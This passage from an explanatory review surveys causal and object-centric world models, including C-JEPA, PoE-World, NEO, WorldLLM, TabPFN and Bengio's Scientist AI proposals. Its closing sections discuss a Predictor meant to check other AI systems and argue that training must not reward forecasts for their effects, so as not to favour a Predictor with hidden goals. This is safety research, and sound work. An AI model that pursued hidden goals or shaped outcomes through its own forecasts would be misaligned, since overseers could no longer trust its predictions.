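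In both games, SPARTAN received a mask showing which pixels belonged to each object. SPARTAN also lacks an identifiability theorem for scenes in which the number of objects varies. It is slower to train, taking up to two weeks on four graphics processors for the traffic data, compared with less than one week for the ordinary model.

### Hiding whole objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer to predict future object slots from past ones without reconstructing pixels. The slots come from a frozen encoder, one that doesn't change during training. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, a family of models that predict encodings. C-JEPA relies on the prediction task to shape the model and doesn't penalize links between slots. The slots are modular, but a single network contains all the dynamics.

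A network like this can often predict a ball well just by continuing its recent motion, and so learn little about collisions. C-JEPA makes that harder by hiding an object. It removes the object's slots from the model's history, except for the earliest one, which identifies the object. The model then has to infer the missing states from the other objects. For example, if a red ball suddenly changes direction, a hidden white ball may have hit it. The loss has two parts:

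loss = error on the hidden past slots + error on all the future slots

At test time nothing in the past is hidden, and the model only predicts forwards.

The main test was CLEVRER, a collection of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual and ask, for instance, what would have happened if one of the objects had been absent. A separate network answered the questions from the slots that C-JEPA predicted. The table gives the share of counterfactual questions answered correctly with two different slot encoders, each using seven slots:

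| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

The best setting gained about 20 percentage points with either encoder, but hiding four objects was best with one encoder and worse than hiding none with the other. Nam and colleagues suggest that the best number of objects to hide depends on how robust the slots are, and acknowledge that slot quality limits the model's performance.

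The counterfactual score is also an indirect measure of causal knowledge. C-JEPA predicts how the video continues as filmed, and the answering network has to infer from this what would have happened with an object removed. A higher score shows that the predicted slots contain more useful information about interactions, but C-JEPA may still be unable to simulate the altered scene correctly.

Hiding an object doesn't necessarily teach the model about causes either. In the lawn example, wet grass is a good clue to hidden rain, even though it has no effect on the rain. Nam and colleagues prove that the best guess about a hidden object must use every other variable that carries extra information about it. These variables can include its effects and objects that share a hidden common cause with it. They say that their use of "causal" isn't a claim to have identified the true causes. *Latent State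 Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly distinguishes object-centric models, which divide up the state, from causal models, which have to capture how interventions change it.

C-JEPA's clearest practical advantage is speed. In Push-T, a simulated robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. A model that represented each image as 196 patches succeeded 91.3% of the time. Replacing the patches with slots cut the input from 75,264 numbers to 768, but success fell to 60.7%. Changing to a JEPA-style predictor raised success to 76.0%, and also hiding an object during training, as C-JEPA does, raised it to 88.7%. C-JEPA took 673 seconds to plan 50 trials, compared with 5,763 for the patch model. For a robot that has to replan often, planning more than eight times faster could easily be worth a drop in success of less than three percentage points.

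A more direct way to teach a model the effects of actions is to intervene on the world. *Do-JEPA* (2026) does this in a simulator. It saves a state, runs it forward once with an action and once with a reference action, and trains the model to predict the difference between the two futures. Compared with a control model that used exactly the same data, this lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% when measured in the model's own encoding, and by 13.5% when measured in physical terms on natural sequences of actions. The method made ordinary predictions less accurate when training started from scratch, but not when it fine-tuned an existing model. It also needs pairs of futures from an identical starting state, which a real robot can't provide.

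### Extracting structure from a large predictor

All the systems so far build in some structure before or during training, and most of their tests use only a few objects. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead start with a large general predictor. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of internet video, whereas VCD learned from 12,000 recordings of four particles. The tokens are codes for small patches of video and their positions.

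Their method, PSI, cycles through three steps. It first trains one transformer to predict any patch from any selection of other patches. This training uses many random orders of the same patches, so the predictor has no built-in division into causes and effects.

The second step extracts structure by changing the input and comparing the predictions:

- To find motion, change the appearance of a spot in one frame and see where the change turns up in the next.
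- To find an object, move a small part of it and see which other pixels move as well.
- To find depth, shift the viewpoint and see how far each part of the scene moves, since nearby things move further.

In the third step, PSI turns the resulting maps of motion, objects and depth into new tokens, mixes them with the video tokens and continues training the same transformer. The model can then predict motion from an image, or an image from a given motion. Kotar and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for extracting motion, and for extracting depth and objects without human labels. They also report that training on the new tokens improved the model's predictions.

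PSI needs no object masks and works on ordinary video, a large advantage over VCD, COMET and SPARTAN. But its structures are closer to variables than to mechanisms. A depth map, for example, describes a scene but not the rules for how it changes, which remain spread throughout one large network.

Kotar and colleagues describe the extraction as causal inference, but changing a patch intervenes only on the model's input. The model then predicts what usually accompanies such a patch in videos. If the patch shows a cup rising from a table, the model might well add a hand, because cups in videos seldom rise by themselves. That would be a good prediction of what a camera would see, but a bad prediction of what the cup's motion causes. The problem matters less for finding objects, since the parts of a cup move together regardless of who lifts it.

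Posner and colleagues doubt that explanations can simply be extracted after training. They cite an experiment in which models predicted the orbits of planets accurately but failed to learn Newton's mechanics. They argue that training itself has to encourage explanatory structure, because no method can extract a mechanism that isn't in the network. PSI partly answers this objection because it uses the structures it extracts in further training, but its objective doesn't reward small or reusable mechanisms.

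The two approaches can also be combined. C-JEPA uses VideoSAUR slots that come from DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, and its training then pushes the model to learn how the objects interact.

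## World models written as small programs

A mechanism can also be a short piece of code. The rule "if the player touches a skull, the player dies" takes a few lines of Python. Code can be far shorter than a table, as it is for the backup system that runs only if all ten office computers are up.

The hard part is finding the right code. A network can improve through small adjustments to its weights, but a small change to a program often breaks it, so a learner has to search through possible programs. A language with 20 symbols has 3.2 million sequences of five symbols and about 10 trillion of ten.

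### A library that grows

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, made the search easier by expanding the language in which programs were written. It worked on a collection of small problems in repeated cycles. In each cycle, it searched for short programs that solved the problems, using a neural network to predict which pieces were likely to help. It then added fragments shared by several solutions to its library as new functions. It also trained the network on the problems it had solved and on new ones it generated by running random programs.

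Suppose a fragment takes 20 bits to write and appears in ten programs. Writing it out every time takes 200 bits. Storing it once in a library and then referring to it by name takes 20 bits plus perhaps 5 per use, or 70 in total, so a description-length prior favours the library. The library also makes the next search easier. If the new function shortens a ten-symbol program to three symbols, the learner has to search 9,261 sequences instead of 10 trillion.

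DreamCoder solved separate problems and didn't model an environment. Baek, Lee and colleagues note in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) that such systems typically rely on a symbolic language that people define in advance, or on examples already grouped by task. Since DreamCoder, large language models have changed the search for programs, because they are trained on a great deal of human code and can often propose a plausible program directly.

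### Multiplying the predictions of many programs

WorldCoder, a system from 2024, asks a language model for a single Python program that describes a whole environment. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that this doesn't scale beyond simple grid worlds, because the search has to get everything right in one large program. Their own system, PoE-World, builds a world model from hundreds of small programs:

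1. Record a short demonstration as lists of objects, with each object's type, position, size and velocity.
2. Show a language model a few steps of the recording and ask what could have caused a change. One answer might be that players touching a ladder get a vertical velocity of −4.
3. Ask the language model to turn each answer into a short function that changes one attribute of one type of object.
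4. Convert each function into a probability distribution over the next state.
5. Multiply the distributions, giving each program a learned weight.
6. Delete programs with weights below 0.01, and repeat the process when new data arrive.

Ten prompting routines look for different kinds of rule, such as how objects move by themselves or what happens when they touch.

The functions are mostly ordinary deterministic code, which the language model wrote better than probabilistic code. If a function sets a velocity to −4, its distribution has a peak at −4 and a little probability everywhere else, so one unexpected observation can't rule the program out. The distribution is uniform over any attribute the function doesn't set, and also whenever the function's condition isn't met.

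The combined prediction is a product of experts, a type of model that Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002:

P(next state | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next state | history)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the distribution from program i and θᵢ is its weight. The product doesn't usually sum to one, so it must be renormalised. Suppose a player stands on a ladder that touches a platform, and the user presses "up". Program A, which covers ladders, gives a 90% chance that the player climbs, while Program B, which covers platforms, gives 20%.

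| | Climbs | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| Program A, weight 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program B, weight 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Divided by the total, 0.26 | 69% | 31% |

If players on ladders usually climb in the recording, training will lower B's weight. At a weight of 0.5, B contributes √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for climbing and √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for not climbing, and the probability of climbing rises to 82%. At a weight of zero, B has no influence and the probability is 90%.

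Because PoE-World multiplies the programs' predictions, irrelevant programs don't affect the result. A program about skulls gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5 here, and this common factor cancels when the product is renormalised. If PoE-World averaged the predictions instead, 100 such programs would lower A's 90% to 50.4%.

Renormalising over complete states would take a lot of computation. Three objects with 20 possible values for each of two velocities have 64 million combinations. PoE-World therefore treats the attributes as independent given the history and renormalises each one separately, which involves only 120 values in this example. As a result, the model can combine individually likely values into an impossible scene. To limit this, PoE-World also learns constraints, for example that the feet of a player on a conveyor belt must be level with the top of the belt.

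Posner and colleagues gave no rule for combining two mechanisms that set the same variable. A product of experts is one such rule, but it suits competing predictions better than forces that add up. If one ball's push would change a third ball's speed by 2 and another ball's push would change it by 3, the correct change might be 5. The product would put most of its probability on 2 and 3, unless the language model wrote a separate program for double collisions.

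Training chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. This penalty is the same for one program with a weight of 1 as for two identical programs with weights of 0.5 each. Pruning therefore removes bad programs more reliably than redundant ones.

The programs read the whole history instead of sharing a hidden state. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this because adding a hidden variable, such as how long the player has been falling, would change the inputs of every program. With the history available, the language model can add a program about falling without changing the others.

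### PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room with ladders, a rope and a moving skull to reach a key. PoE-World received one demonstration per game, each under 1,000 frames. The demonstrations showed how the games work but not how to win, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge earned no points. They also built a variant of each game without recording a new demonstration. The Pong variant has three balls and three opponents, and the Montezuma variant has more skulls and a different layout.

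A planner searched for actions using the learned model, and the agent could take up to 3,000 further steps in the game before evaluation. The main comparisons were PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model; ReAct, which lets a language model choose the actions directly; and WorldCoder, which used the same demonstrations and planner as PoE-World. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, and reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge earns 100 points.

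| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much more from little data but still lost at Pong by about 21 to 9. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO never reached the key, though it had no demonstration and had to discover the goal. WorldCoder is a fairer comparison. Its programs had fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly around the map. PoE-World's model had over 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement.

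The scores of 100 also make the system look more reliable than it was. The researchers ran the planner three times on each learned model and counted the repeated runs as part of training. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts in the original game and four of nine in the variant.

On 1,000 frames of random play in Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next scene correctly 31% of the time, and WorldCoder 10%. Removing the constraints lowered PoE-World's accuracy only to 30%, but successful plans fell from five in nine to two in nine. A planner chains many predictions, so a few impossible scenes can ruin a plan even if they hardly affect average accuracy.

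These results are stronger evidence for splitting the model into parts than for writing it in code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that the two choices are separate, since a program can be monolithic and a neural network can be factored.

### Learned codes instead of written rules

Baek and colleagues also compose programs from reusable pieces, but their system learns the pieces with a neural network. The system, called the Neural Theorizer or NEO, learns from pairs of observations taken before and after a change. It has a codebook of symbols that start with no meaning. One network takes the current state and the target as input and selects a symbol. A second network, shared by all examples, applies that symbol to the state. These two steps repeat until the state matches the target, and the sequence of symbols is the program.

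During training, NEO chooses the program's length k by minimising

λᵏ · (error after k steps)

With λ = 1.2, an extra step is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by more than a sixth. This is a rough version of description length that counts steps instead of bits.

In one test, an object moved around a 10 by 10 grid. The training programs had one to three moves and included only a third of the possible combinations. NEO had to infer a program from one pair of observations and then apply it to a different starting position. It succeeded on 93% of tests with unseen combinations and on 85% with longer programs of up to eight moves. A model that used a single symbol for each whole change scored 98% on familiar combinations and 0% on new ones. Another model, which used a list of continuous numbers instead of symbols, reproduced 43% of the new changes it was shown but transferred none of them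 to another starting position, apparently because it had stored the outcome instead of the rule.

Longer programs were much harder to find in a test with multiplication. To explain how 73 became 273,750, for example, NEO had to multiply by 5 four times, by 3 once and by 2 once. After training on programs of up to three steps, it solved only 2% to 4% of transfer tests with four to six steps. When it sampled 1,024 programs and took a majority vote, it solved 52% to 71%. NEO had evidently learned the right operations but rarely combined them correctly in one attempt.

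It's less clear that preferring short programs helped. In the grid test with 36 symbols, setting λ to 1.2 reduced transfer to unseen combinations from 98% to 16%, because NEO merged several moves into single symbols. With λ = 0.8, which rewards longer programs, transfer was still 96%. By contrast, NEO failed completely without the requirement that every intermediate state correspond to a valid observation.

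NEO can explain a change only after it has been observed, because the network that selects symbols needs the target as input. To forecast, it would also have to learn when each operation happens, as COMET does in its composition phase. Baek and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the learned symbols may not match human concepts or true causes.

### Theories in plain language

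A theory doesn't have to be executable. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, write theories as sentences and put them in a language model's prompt. Their system has three parts:

- The Statistician is a language model that gives the probability of the next state from the current state, the action and the theories.
- The Scientist is a language model that suggests revised theories after seeing recent observations.
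- The Experimenter is a small network that explores the environment and earns rewards for finding events that the Statistician considered unlikely.

The system accepts or rejects a new theory by comparing how probable the observations are under the old and new theories, as in the random walk over causal graphs. This rule gives correct posterior samples only if a move from one theory to another is as likely to be proposed as the reverse move, and nothing ensures that a language model's suggestions meet this condition. It is therefore safer to regard the procedure as a search for good theories.

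The test environment was a text game in which water makes a seed grow, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore, and two grown plants feed a big herbivore. Each run had 400 rounds, with 150 new observations and five proposals per round. The Statistician and the Scientist both used Phi-3-mini, a small language model. The table shows how often the true next state was among the Statistician's top three predictions.

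| Event | No theories | With theories | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up one object | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Growing a small herbivore | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Growing a big herbivore | 0% | 29% | 100% |

The theories improved predictions of growth but made one simple event harder to predict. Fine-tuning, which changes the language model's weights, worked much better on the same observations. When a hand-written Experimenter worked from easy events to hard ones, the figures for the three kinds of growth rose to 85%, 60% and 54%, so the choice of experiments caused some of the weakness.

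Levy and colleagues expected the theories to generalise better than fine-tuning. When they tested this by changing the wording of the game's observations, the theories' accuracy on all three kinds of growth fell to zero. The fine-tuned model also did poorly, but scored 7%, 21% and 67%. The Scientist had often copied particular observations into its theories, and these no longer matched the wording. Levy and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the small language model and partly to the lack of any preference for short theories.

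Writing a mechanism down does not guarantee that a world model's predictions will follow it. When PoE-World runs a function, the code determines the prediction. WorldLLM's predictor is still monolithic, because a single large network takes the theory as input and may not apply it correctly.

### Language-model proposals tested by experiment

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives the language model a narrower job. It proposes possible models as equations or code, and conventional algorithms do all the fitting, weighting and prediction. The agent repeats the following steps:

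1. Fit the parameters of every model in the current pool.
2. Weight each model by its marginal likelihood, or by BIC as a shortcut.
3. Run the experiment on which the models disagree most.
4. If the best model fits poorly, show the language model the data, and in some cases the errors, and ask for new models.

The agent measures disagreement as

Σₘ P(m | data) · (prediction of model m − average prediction)² / noise variance

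Suppose two equally probable models predict 10 and 14 for one experiment, and both predict 12 for another. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the first experiment scores 1 and the second scores 0. The score approximates the expected information gain, which was also zero for rebooting both office servers.

Murphy tested the agent on three kinds of simulated system:

| Test | What the agent has to model | Experiments |
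|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | How seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity, set the rate of a reaction | 3 given, 22 chosen |
| Glucose | How a virtual diabetic patient responds to meals and insulin | 2 given, 4 chosen |
| Neurons | How a noisy nerve cell responds to electrical pulses | 2 given, 8 chosen |

In all three, the agent predicted the outcomes of new experiments better than the same language model did when predicting directly from the data. This held even when the language model received the experiments the agent had chosen. Using the language model to write down a mechanism and then fitting it therefore seems to work better than asking the model for answers, though Murphy notes that he didn't match the amount of computation between the two methods.

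Three chemistry examples, each evaluated after 15 experiments, show where the method works and fails. The comparison method, LLM-AutoSciLab, combines a language model with an evolutionary search over formulas. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass.

| True rate law | Murphy's agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Rate levels off as concentration rises | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | 0.033 | 0.750 |
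| Rate follows a power of the concentration | 0.115 | 0.018 |

In the second case, the agent found the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, while the rival's formula included temperature raised to the power 25.8. In the third case, the agent chose a law that levels off even though the true rate keeps rising. Different hidden mechanisms can respond to interventions in similar ways, so good predictions don't guarantee the right mechanism. Murphy scores predictions for this reason.

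The agent also started the chemistry test with nine standard rate laws, so its success was only partly due to the language model.

The neuron test shows that the same proposed models can look good or useless depending on whether the inference that follows allows for noise. Murphy gave several versions of the agent the same proposed models and the same experiments. For one neuron, a version that treated the cell's behaviour as random had an error of 0.38, while a version with deterministic equations had an error of 7.41.

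### Where the proposals run out

A posterior over proposed models reserves no probability for models that the language model hasn't suggested. If the agent gives a rate law a probability of 99%, that is its share of the probability within the pool. The check for poor fit is meant to detect when the pool lacks a good model, and it can work. In one chemistry run, the agent asked for new laws after 6 and 15 experiments, and a law from the later request sharply reduced the error. But the check uses the median error, so one informative failure among many good predictions may not trigger it.

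The language model can also distort the comparison, because in Murphy's agent it may set each parameter's allowed range after seeing the data. Suppose it halves the ranges of five parameters around their best values. The marginal likelihood rises by a factor of up to 32 without any improvement in fit, because the average no longer includes the poor values outside the new ranges. This weakens the Occam effect. Murphy warns that the weights aren't calibrated probabilities, and suggests fixing the ranges in advance or judging new models only on later data.

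Testing a proposed model takes more computation than proposing it. In the neuron experiments, the agent tracks 64 parameter settings for each model and simulates 128 random paths for each setting, so each new experiment takes 8,192 simulations per model, on top of the initial fitting. WorldLLM computes about 360,000 next-state probabilities per run just to compare theories. PoE-World's programs are easier to score because they are short and predict one step at a time, but learning a model still takes about eight hours and $20 of language-model use.

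The systems have also worked only in fairly simple worlds. PoE-World modelled two games, and WorldLLM modelled four types of object. NEO's pieces were moves on a grid, multiplications and basic image edits. None of the systems modelled soft materials, crowds or a cluttered kitchen, where short rules that predict well may be hard to write.

All of them except NEO also start with variables that people chose. WorldLLM reads text, and Murphy's agent receives labelled quantities such as glucose and voltage. PoE-World takes its objects from a program that reads the Atari console's memory. That program made so many mistakes that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching, and many of the learned rules depend on it.

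## Separating the world model from the inference machine

A correct world model may not contain the answers to most questions about its world. PoE-World's programs describe what happens when the player in Montezuma's Revenge jumps or touches a ladder, but they don't include a route to the key, so a planner had to search for one. In 2023, Bengio and Hu argued that AI systems in general should have a world model that holds the knowledge and a separate inference machine that computes answers from it.

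Bengio and Hu describe separating the world model from the inference machine as an old idea. The expert systems of the 1980s kept hand-written rules separate from the engine that reasoned with them. Bengio and Hu want the system to learn its knowledge from data and to use a very large neural network as the engine.

### Compact knowledge and expensive search

The world model and the inference machine are limited by different resources. The world model has to learn from real observations, which are limited. If it has too much capacity, it can fit chance patterns in the data, so it should be as compact as the observations allow. Bengio and Hu would accept a world model made of written rules, or a neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question.

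Computation limits the inference machine. The world model already determines the right answers, but finding them requires searching an enormous number of candidates. A larger network can approximate that search more closely, so Bengio and Hu think the inference machine is the part that benefits from scaling.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on about one page of code. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements, not all of them legal. In principle the rules determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work through all the continuations. Programs that play at a superhuman level rely on large neural networks to judge positions.

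Physics is similar. The equations that govern a molecule are short, but predicting the molecule's properties from them takes costly simulations or large networks.

A large language model uses one network as both its world model and its inference machine, which Bengio and Hu regard as a serious weakness. The network needs to be big to reason well, but a big network can also learn an overcomplicated model of the world from its training data.

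### Why working backwards is hard

Suppose a heating system has 40 possible faults, each present or absent, and symptoms that each depend on three of the faults. Given a list of faults, a program can compute the symptoms almost instantly. Inferring the faults from the symptoms is much harder, because there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of faults. To find the exact probability of a leaking valve, a program can add up the probabilities of all combinations that include the leak and produce the symptoms, then divide by the total probability of all combinations that produce the symptoms. At a million combinations a second, this takes about 13 days for 40 faults and would take over 36,000 years for 60.

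Some structures allow shortcuts. If every symptom depended on a single fault, the problem would split into 40 separate ones with two options each. If the variables formed a chain, a program could work along it from one end, carrying forward only two probabilities at a time. Inference becomes hard when each symptom depends on several faults and each fault affects several symptoms.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such graphs is intractable in general. Turning a logic puzzle into a causal graph helps show why. The puzzle has 40 yes-or-no variables and a list of constraints, each involving three variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment satisfies every constraint.

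1. Make each variable a fair coin flip.
2. Give each constraint a mechanism with three parents, which outputs 1 if the constraint holds.
3. Add a chain of mechanisms with two parents each, so that the last one outputs 1 only if every constraint holds.

The probability that the last output is 1 equals the number of solutions divided by 2⁴⁰. A method that could quickly compute such probabilities in every graph could also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and most computer scientists believe no method can. Each mechanism in the graph has at most three parents, so keeping mechanisms small doesn't guarantee fast inference.

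Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is intractable in the worst case. So a trained inference machine will, at best, be accurate only on the kinds of question it was trained on.

### Learning to answer from simulations

Amortised inference means training a network in advance so that it quickly gives the answers a slow search would otherwise compute. Bengio and Hu compare it to a scientist who practises solving problems through two decades of schooling and becomes much faster at answering hard questions in her field.

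Computing symptoms from faults is easy, so a program can use the world model to generate training examples for the network. It draws a random set of faults from the model, computes the symptoms, and gives the network only the symptoms. It then corrects the network's guess using the faults it drew. The number of examples is limited only by computing time, so Bengio and Hu expect that even a very large network won't easily overfit them.

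The network also learns how uncertain its predictions should be. Suppose the office laptop has an unknown chance of working at each step, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A program draws a chance at random, simulates 11 steps with it, and repeats this many times. Among the logs in which the laptop works on 8 of the first 10 steps, it works on the eleventh 75% of the time. A network trained to predict the eleventh step from such a log therefore does best by answering 75%, which is the exact Bayesian answer, even though the program never applied Bayes' rule.

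More generally, training minimises

average over simulated datasets D of −log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer y to question x. The loss is lowest when q(y | x, D) = P(y | x, D), which is the prediction averaged over the posterior.

Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and colleagues used simulated examples like this in 1995, in the wake-sleep algorithm. It trains a generative network to produce data from hidden causes and an inference network to infer the causes from data. In the sleep phase, the generative network produces simulated data, and the inference network learns to recover the causes. In the wake phase, the inference network infers causes for real data, and the generative network learns to produce the data from them. Early in training, the simulated data may look nothing like real data, which limits how much the inference network gains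 from it. DreamCoder later adopted the idea, training its search network partly on random programs.

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the method to whole datasets. It is a transformer that predicts missing entries in one column of a table, such as the diagnoses in a table of patients. For each training example, a program draws a new random structural causal model from a prior that favours simple ones, generates a table from it, and hides some entries in one column. The transformer reads the rest of the table and predicts the hidden entries. After training, it can read an unfamiliar real table and predict the missing entries without any change to its weights.

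The second version, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2025, trained on about 130 million simulated tables. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rival methods that had had four hours of tuning. The designers have also raised the size of table that TabPFN can handle:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | 1,000 | 100 |
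| TabPFN v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 50,000 | 2,000 |

TabPFN shows that a network can learn inference from simulations and then work on real data, which is good evidence for half of Bengio and Hu's argument. It doesn't test the other half, because people wrote the prior over causal models by hand, so the system didn't have to learn a world model.

It also answers questions about observations, not interventions. Given enough records from the lawn, it would put the chance of rain at about 31% even after the neighbour wet the grass with his hose. To get the right answer, 20%, the designers would have to simulate interventions as well.

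### Scientist AI in 2025

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal for Scientist AI uses this separation. The system would have no goals of its own, and people could use it for research or to check the actions of other AI systems.

Its world model is a neural network that generates causal theories. Given the observations, the network should produce each theory with a frequency equal to its posterior probability under a description-length prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it with methods such as GFlowNets. Each sample describes part of a causal model, including some variables, their values, and which variables directly cause which others.

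These samples then help to train a second network, the inference machine. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns a probability that should match

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) · P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over theories T. (The formula assumes that the question itself isn't evidence for or against a theory.) For example, suppose two theories about a new drug explain the trial data equally well. One implies a 10% chance of serious harm to a patient and the other a 0.1% chance. The average is about 5%, so a safety check with a limit of 1% would reject the drug. A system that had settled on the second theory alone would have approved it.

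The theories and questions consist of statements that are true or false. An ordinary language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, so it splits the probability of one event among "the lawn is soaked" and every other way of saying the same thing. Scientist AI should assign a probability to the event itself. This allows a chain of reasoning to be checked by multiplying the probability of each statement given the ones before it.

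Bengio and colleagues argue that this design needs much less real data than a language model does. The real data only have to identify the best theories, and these may be short. Simulations can then provide practice in answering questions, including questions about dangerous situations that hardly appear in the data. AlphaGo similarly benefited from games generated from the rules, whereas programs that only imitate human games can at best learn to play like the best humans.

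An inference machine can be wrong because it has had too little training, even if the data are plentiful. Bengio and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. More computation alone reduces it, unlike uncertainty from a lack of data.

The theory generator has a harder problem, which they compare to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot she visits, but can't rule out a higher peak somewhere else. A theory generator can likewise score any theory it proposes and still miss a better one. They suggest giving it all existing scientific theories as starting points. This would keep it from overlooking those theories, but it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

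### The 2026 version

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the causal theories more precisely, with one yes-or-no variable for each statement in natural language, mathematics or code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement. "Hello!" isn't, because it can't be true or false, but the statement that a certain person said hello is valid.

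There are infinitely many statements, so nobody can write out a mechanism for each. A causal model is therefore a program. Given any statement, the program returns its finite set of parents, its noise variables and its mechanism. A short program can cover an unlimited number of statements, much as Newton's law of gravitation covers every pair of bodies. The suggested prior favours short programs, and the system should match the resulting posterior given a dataset.

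The dataset needs preparation because people write many things that aren't true. If a flat-earth society claims that the Earth accelerates upwards, the prepared dataset records only that the society made the claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate, hidden variable. One hidden variable can explain what many sources wrote, and Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to favour such explanations because they are compact. Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs can go in directly as facts.

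The design has two learned parts, a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor gives the probability of a statement in a given context. The Explainer proposes hidden statements that may help with the question, which for a mathematical conjecture could be a sketch of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely these statements are and averages over the possibilities.

On the lawn, the question might be whether it rained, given that the grass is wet. Suppose the Explainer proposes the statement "the sprinkler ran". With the numbers from the original lawn model, a perfect Predictor would reason as follows:

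| Hidden statement | Probability, given wet grass | Chance of rain in that case |
|---|---|---|
| The sprinkler ran | 66% | 5% |
| The sprinkler didn't run | 34% | 82% |

The weighted average is 31%, the same as the direct answer. Answering the smaller questions first doesn't improve a perfect Predictor's answer, but it might improve an imperfect one's, because the smaller questions can be easier to answer accurately than the original.

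The separation means something different in the 2026 pipeline, which has no separate world-model component. In 2025, one network generated theories and another learned from them. In 2026, the causal programs define the posterior that the Predictor should match, but the Predictor has to store what it learns about the world in its own weights. Bengio and colleagues refer at one point to the Predictor's world model. They also describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation, not as an independent source of truth.

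| | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theories | One network generates them | They define the target of training |
| Answers | A second network, the inference machine | The Predictor, with or without the Explainer |
| Training material | Simulations from the world model, possibly with real data | A fixed dataset of prepared statements, with hidden statements from the Explainer |

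Knowledge and inference are still separate in the mathematics, but no longer clearly separate in the machine. The newer design still differs from a language model in its training data and in the answer it is meant to produce.

The Predictor also accounts for the effects of its own forecasts, which it treats as interventions. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of probability q raises the chance to 10% plus 0.8 times q. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 50%. Publishing it would make a run five times as likely, so a separate safety check might withhold it. That check can depend on the consequences of publishing, but the Predictor's training must never reward a forecast for what happens after its release. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such rewards, training does not directly favor a Predictor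 with hidden goals.

They prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small or limited, but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions.

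### What remains unbuilt

The 2026 paper specifies a system but doesn't build one, and it reports no experiments. It lists the requirements for preparing the dataset but gives no finished algorithm. Preparing the data is a large task, since a program would have to turn ordinary text into attributed claims and decide which records count as facts. Bengio and colleagues leave an efficient way to approximate the posterior, with reliable estimates of uncertainty, to future work.

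Some of the hardest steps in the argument are assumptions, including that the trained Predictor converges to the Bayesian posterior on the questions people ask it. If that holds, cases of unjustified confidence provably become rare as training continues. The main engineering question is whether a network can get close enough to the posterior with a practical amount of training.

Every future variable must also share its mechanism with some past variable. This lets the Predictor apply what it learned from old data, but it limits how the model can represent change. When the gardener shuts off the water for the first time, the sprinkler can't get a new mechanism. Its old mechanism must already include the water supply as a parent, so that the model can represent the shutoff as a change in the water supply. A dataset in which the water was always on contains little evidence about what that mechanism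 does when the water is off.

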